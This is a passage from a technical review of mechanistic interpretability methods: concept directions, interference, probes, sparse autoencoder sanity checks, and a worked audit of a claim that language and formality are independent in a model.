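Two networks with 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, trained from different random starts, had similar real weights but different interference weights. In a harder task, with 128 concepts in 16 dimensions, the two kinds overlapped in size, so deleting the small weights would not separate them. Both definitions also require too much computation for large models. Ten million concepts have 100 trillion possible connections, so researchers would need approximations that take less computation, such as each connection's average effect on ordinary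 inputs.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests one such approximation on the harder toy task. The method ranks the virtual weights by importance. Filtering out interference by keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave this small network a lower loss than keeping them all. Methods that split a trained network's weights into components have a similar aim, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether they separate intended connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

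It isn't yet known whether researchers can ignore interference weights when they study a model's useful computation. Olah and colleagues think researchers probably can, because these weights don't improve the model's performance and training would remove them if the model had enough dimensions. But they aren't fully convinced, and they say the answer may determine whether anyone can analyze a whole model rather than its behavior on single examples.

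The main reason for doubt is that interference weights still affect the output. They may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model fail. A definition based on average loss can also miss their importance, because a connection between two concepts that almost never occur together adds almost nothing to the training loss. That connection can still matter when an attacker combines the concepts, or when a steering vector activates one of them far more strongly than ordinary text would.

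## Tests for a claimed concept geometry

Two concepts can have orthogonal directions and still interfere when a researcher reads or changes one of them. The evidence for a claim about a model's concept structure therefore needs to match the claim. For example, a probe score supports claims about reading a concept but not about controlling it.

### Six levels of evidence

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a concept into six levels:

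1. *Present.* Some decoder estimates the concept's value better than a predictor that never sees the activation.
2. *Accessible.* A stated kind of decoder, such as a linear probe, reaches a chosen accuracy.
3. *Identified.* Researchers have recovered the concept's representation direction, up to sign and scale.
4. *Substitutable.* The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations.
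5. *Causally used.* Changing the concept changes the model's behavior through the claimed pathway.
6. *Mechanistically faithful.* The explanation predicts the results of interventions that it was not fitted to.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. When two rare concepts share one dimension in opposite directions, both are present, but no linear probe gets an R² above 0.5 for either. In the brain-imaging example, the signal was accessible, since the probe (1, −1) recovered it perfectly, but that probe did not identify the signal's direction, which was (1, 0).

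Identified directions may also fail as a substitute for the original activations. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment by Bal in which 22 directions learned by a sparse autoencoder had cosines above 0.90 with known concepts. In a well-trained autoencoder, two of the matching latents stayed inactive whenever their concept was present, and in a degraded one, up to 17 did. A reconstruction from such latents omits the concept unless other latents supply it.

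A good substitute can contain parts that the model doesn't use. Braun and colleagues found 593 latents in one autoencoder clustered around a single high-variance direction, yet disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

The weekday circle is an example of the difference between the last two levels. Llama-3.1-8B uses the circle, since changing an activation's position on it changes the model's answer, but the model doesn't calculate by moving around the circle.

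A concept can also reach a higher level without reaching a lower one. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a small part, chosen for its effect on the model's likely words, and a remainder. The small part held only 6–7% of the variance, so it would be a poor substitute for the whole vector. But swapping it for another concept's small part put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in 5%.

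A cosine between two concept directions is meaningful only if both directions are identified. Showing that the concepts can be changed separately also requires an intervention, because that is a claim about causal use.

### A linearity claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues turn their demand for a named model, layer, concept and dataset into a form of the linear representation hypothesis that an experiment can refute. Specifying the concept includes giving a rule for labeling inputs, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The concept is linearly represented if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

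average error of Wh + b ≤ ε.

For example, someone might claim that a linear probe on layer 12 of a particular model can tell French from English Wikipedia paragraphs with an error rate of at most 2%. The claim is false if the best linear probe has an error rate of 5%.

Lee and colleagues call this a claim about the *formation* of a representation. To make a claim about its *use*, a researcher must also specify an intervention and predict how it should change the output.

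Naming the layer matters because the main theorems about linear structure in language models apply only to the final layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Nobody has explained this difference. Naming the concept matters too. Lee and colleagues cite a study of two language models by Merullo and colleagues, which found that the relation between countries and capitals was linear but the relation between companies and their CEOs wasn't. Relations tended to be linear when the pairs occurred together often in the training data.

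The error must also be low on new texts. In 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe with a constant can fit any yes/no labeling of 2,049 activations, unless the activations lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions. Hewitt and Liang measure this problem with control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. Selectivity, the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the arbitrary ones, shows how much of the performance comes from the representation.

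### Statistical tests of linearity

A few researchers have treated linearity as a statistical hypothesis. Lee and colleagues discuss two examples:

- Guo and colleagues tested whether attributes such as gender, age and occupation add up linearly in embeddings. The fit was significantly better than when they randomly reassigned the attributes to the embeddings.
- Reizinger and colleagues used human labels for properties of images, such as an object's size or position. Linear decoders predicted these labels significantly better than chance from the second-to-last layer of two image classifiers.

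Both tests reject a null hypothesis, an assumption about what the data would look like without the effect. Lee and colleagues point out that choosing this hypothesis requires strong assumptions about how activations would look without linear representations, and that rejecting it doesn't show that the linear model is right. Random reassignment, for example, destroys nonlinear relations as well as linear ones.

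A probe can also beat chance by a statistically significant margin without being accurate. On 10,000 texts, half of them French, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A probe with 52% accuracy would be useless even though it scored four standard deviations above chance. The form Lee and colleagues propose avoids this problem by setting the tolerance in advance.

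### Sparse autoencoders with near-random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much standard scores depend on learned directions by restricting parts of an autoencoder during training. One control fixed the decoder directions at random values. Another let them change but kept each direction's cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the encoder instead.

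The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. In one test, a language model described a latent based on the texts that activated it most. The score measured how well that description predicted the latent's activity on other texts. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the one with the 0.8 limit scored 0.88.

The table shows three other scores for different limits. Single-latent probing measures how well the best latent detects a named concept. Causal editing measures whether editing latents can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

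| Minimum cosine with random start | Largest possible learned component | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (decoder fixed) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. This is convincing for the descriptions and for single-latent probing, where even autoencoders with fixed random directions scored almost as well as fully trained ones. The encoder could still learn in that control, and with 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by chance.

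The causal editing result is less damaging. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, including a true concept direction, so these autoencoders could learn a lot about the concepts. When the directions were held fixed, causal editing fell to 0.56, well outside the variation between training runs.

Across three layers of two models, fully trained autoencoders also scored significantly higher than the controls in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. In two of the three layers, every autoencoder scored close to 0.5 on causal editing, so that test could hardly distinguish between them. Shi and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues' stricter causal test on GPT-2, in which a fixed random decoder did much worse than trained ones.

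Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls with every new type of autoencoder and comparing the gap on each metric separately. Each control takes about 12 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor.

Human descriptions need a similar control. Shi and colleagues report a study of the language model BERT in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that scored highest along a direction. They found a pattern for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

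### Readable combinations in a random network

Probes can also succeed on functions that a network never learned. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that take N yes/no inputs and make the AND of every pair linearly readable. For example, the AND of "French" and "formal" is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise.

A single neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(z_1 + z_2 − 1), but 1,000 inputs have 499,500 pairs. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with far fewer neurons and random weights is enough if few inputs are active. Each neuron adds up its weights for the active inputs and applies a ReLU. The AND of inputs 1 and 2 can then be read as follows:

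1. Add the activations of all neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign.
2. Subtract the activations of the other neurons.
3. Rescale the result so that it averages 1 when both inputs are active.

When both inputs are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. If the weights follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and no other input is active, the average activation is 0.80 in the same-sign group and 0.33 in the opposite-sign group. If either input is inactive, its weight doesn't affect any activation, so both groups have the same average and the reading is about 0.

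When exactly two of 1,000 inputs are active, 2,048 random neurons are enough. A Gaussian estimate gives about a 3% chance that at least one of the 499,500 readings falls on the wrong side of 0.5. With ten active inputs, keeping the noise this low would take about 80,000 neurons.

Nothing in this network uses the ANDs. A probe that detects "informal French" in a language model might therefore be reading a combination that random weights would also produce. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why probes can read arbitrary combinations of concepts in language models. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a later study of the same task, treats the readout as a stand-in for either a linear probe or the model's later layers, but an accurate readout doesn't show which applies.

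One check is to run the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. In a chess experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, probes for castling rights scored 0.89 on an untrained network, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the notation.

Hänni and colleagues show that linear probes can perfectly separate each of two concepts, with orthogonal readout directions, even though no MLP layer can make the concepts' AND linearly separable. This can happen when the gap between "present" and "absent" readings is extremely small. Requiring each reading to be close to 0 when the concept is absent and close to 1 when it is present rules this out.

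### An audit of one claim

Suppose a researcher claims that "language and formality are independent in this 2,048-dimensional model because their directions have cosine 0.03." The languages are French and English, and each direction is a difference of means. To test the claim, we first need to know which layer and texts the researcher used, and the rule for labeling a text as formal.

"Independent" is also ambiguous. It could mean that formality is equally common in both languages, which we can check by counting texts. It could also mean that the model's language and formality can be changed separately.

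**Chance and noise.** A cosine of 0.03 is ordinary for random directions in 2,048 dimensions, where about 82% of pairs are closer to a right angle. For raw activations, we also need the cosines that the same method gives for shuffled labels and unrelated concepts. If 0.03 is within that range, it is not evidence that language and formality have a special relation or that the model keeps them apart.

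Noise in the estimates also pulls cosines toward 0. We can measure this noise by estimating each direction twice, from separate sets of texts. If the two estimates of each concept's direction have a cosine of 0.5, noise makes up half of each estimate's squared length, and a true cosine of 0.06 will appear as 0.03.

**Changed correlations.** Correlated labels can make the measured overlap between two concepts much smaller than the true overlap. Suppose 35% of the French texts and 65% of the English ones are formal, with equal numbers of texts in each language, giving the two concepts a correlation of −0.3. If their true directions have equal length and a cosine of 0.57, the directions estimated from differences of means have a cosine of 0.03.

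Using equal numbers of all four combinations removes this effect. Reversing the imbalance provides a further check. If the balanced cosine is 0.03, the additive model predicts a cosine of 0.57 at a correlation of +0.3. A clearly different result would suggest that the additive model doesn't hold here or that an unlabeled concept, such as topic, differs between the groups.

**Readout and representation.** Next, we train a formality probe and compare its average reading for French and English texts of equal formality. Under the additive model, the difference is b_formal · a_French, the interference from language. If it is 0.4, the probe reads 0.4 higher on French text than on equally formal English text, no matter how small the cosine between the representation directions is. We check the language probe in the same way.

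**Rare combinations.** Informal French may be so rare that mistakes on it barely affect overall accuracy. We should therefore leave it out of training and report accuracy on it separately. With 200 such texts, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Low accuracy wouldn't show that the information is missing from the network.

We can also use the four group averages to test whether formality means the same thing in both languages. Under the additive model, formal minus informal French should equal formal minus informal English, apart from noise. The two differences may well be unequal, because French has a formal and an informal word for "you" and modern English doesn't.

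Finally, we intervene by adding the French direction to activations for English prompts and measuring the language and formality of the output. We then steer formality in each language and check whether the language changes. We use random vectors of the same length as a control.

Researchers should set the largest acceptable side effect in advance, because a small experiment can miss a real one. If the change in formality between paired outputs has a standard deviation of 1 point on the rating scale, 384 pairs are enough to estimate the average change to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence. The raters or classifier must also judge formality consistently in both languages.

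| Test | If the result favors the claim | If it doesn't | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and noise | The directions are nearly orthogonal, as random ones would be | They overlap for some unknown reason, or the estimates are too noisy | Little computation |
| Changed correlations | The imbalance in the texts was not hiding an overlap | The original cosine partly described the texts | Labels for both concepts |
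| Readout and representation | Linear probes can read each concept with little interference from the other | The readings interfere despite the small cosine | One probe per concept |
| Rare combinations | The probes also work on the unusual combination tested | The probes depend on familiar combinations | Finding or writing rare texts |
| Intervention | Each concept can be changed separately, for the layer, prompts and strengths tested | Steering couples them, at this layer or later | Generating and rating many texts |

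The first four tests need little compute once the labels exist. Activations for 10,000 texts contain about 20 million numbers, which a laptop can handle. Steering two concepts at five strengths each, with 384 prompts per strength, requires generating 3,840 texts, plus the unsteered ones for comparison.

Only the intervention tests the researcher's claim. Even if the intervention succeeds, a mechanistic explanation would still have to predict new results, such as the effect of steering language and formality together.

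### Where there is no ground truth

None of these tests can compare the estimated directions with the true ones, because nobody knows the true directions in a trained language model. The comparison is possible with synthetic data, where the true directions are known. In a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions.

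Board games are an intermediate case because the rules define the true state of the board, but the model's directions are unknown. Shi and colleagues describe a chess study by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoder latents seemed to reconstruct the board from an early layer, with a score of 0.52. When the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01.

Formality has no such rules. The labels are human judgments, and researchers can only control for shortcuts that they have thought of.
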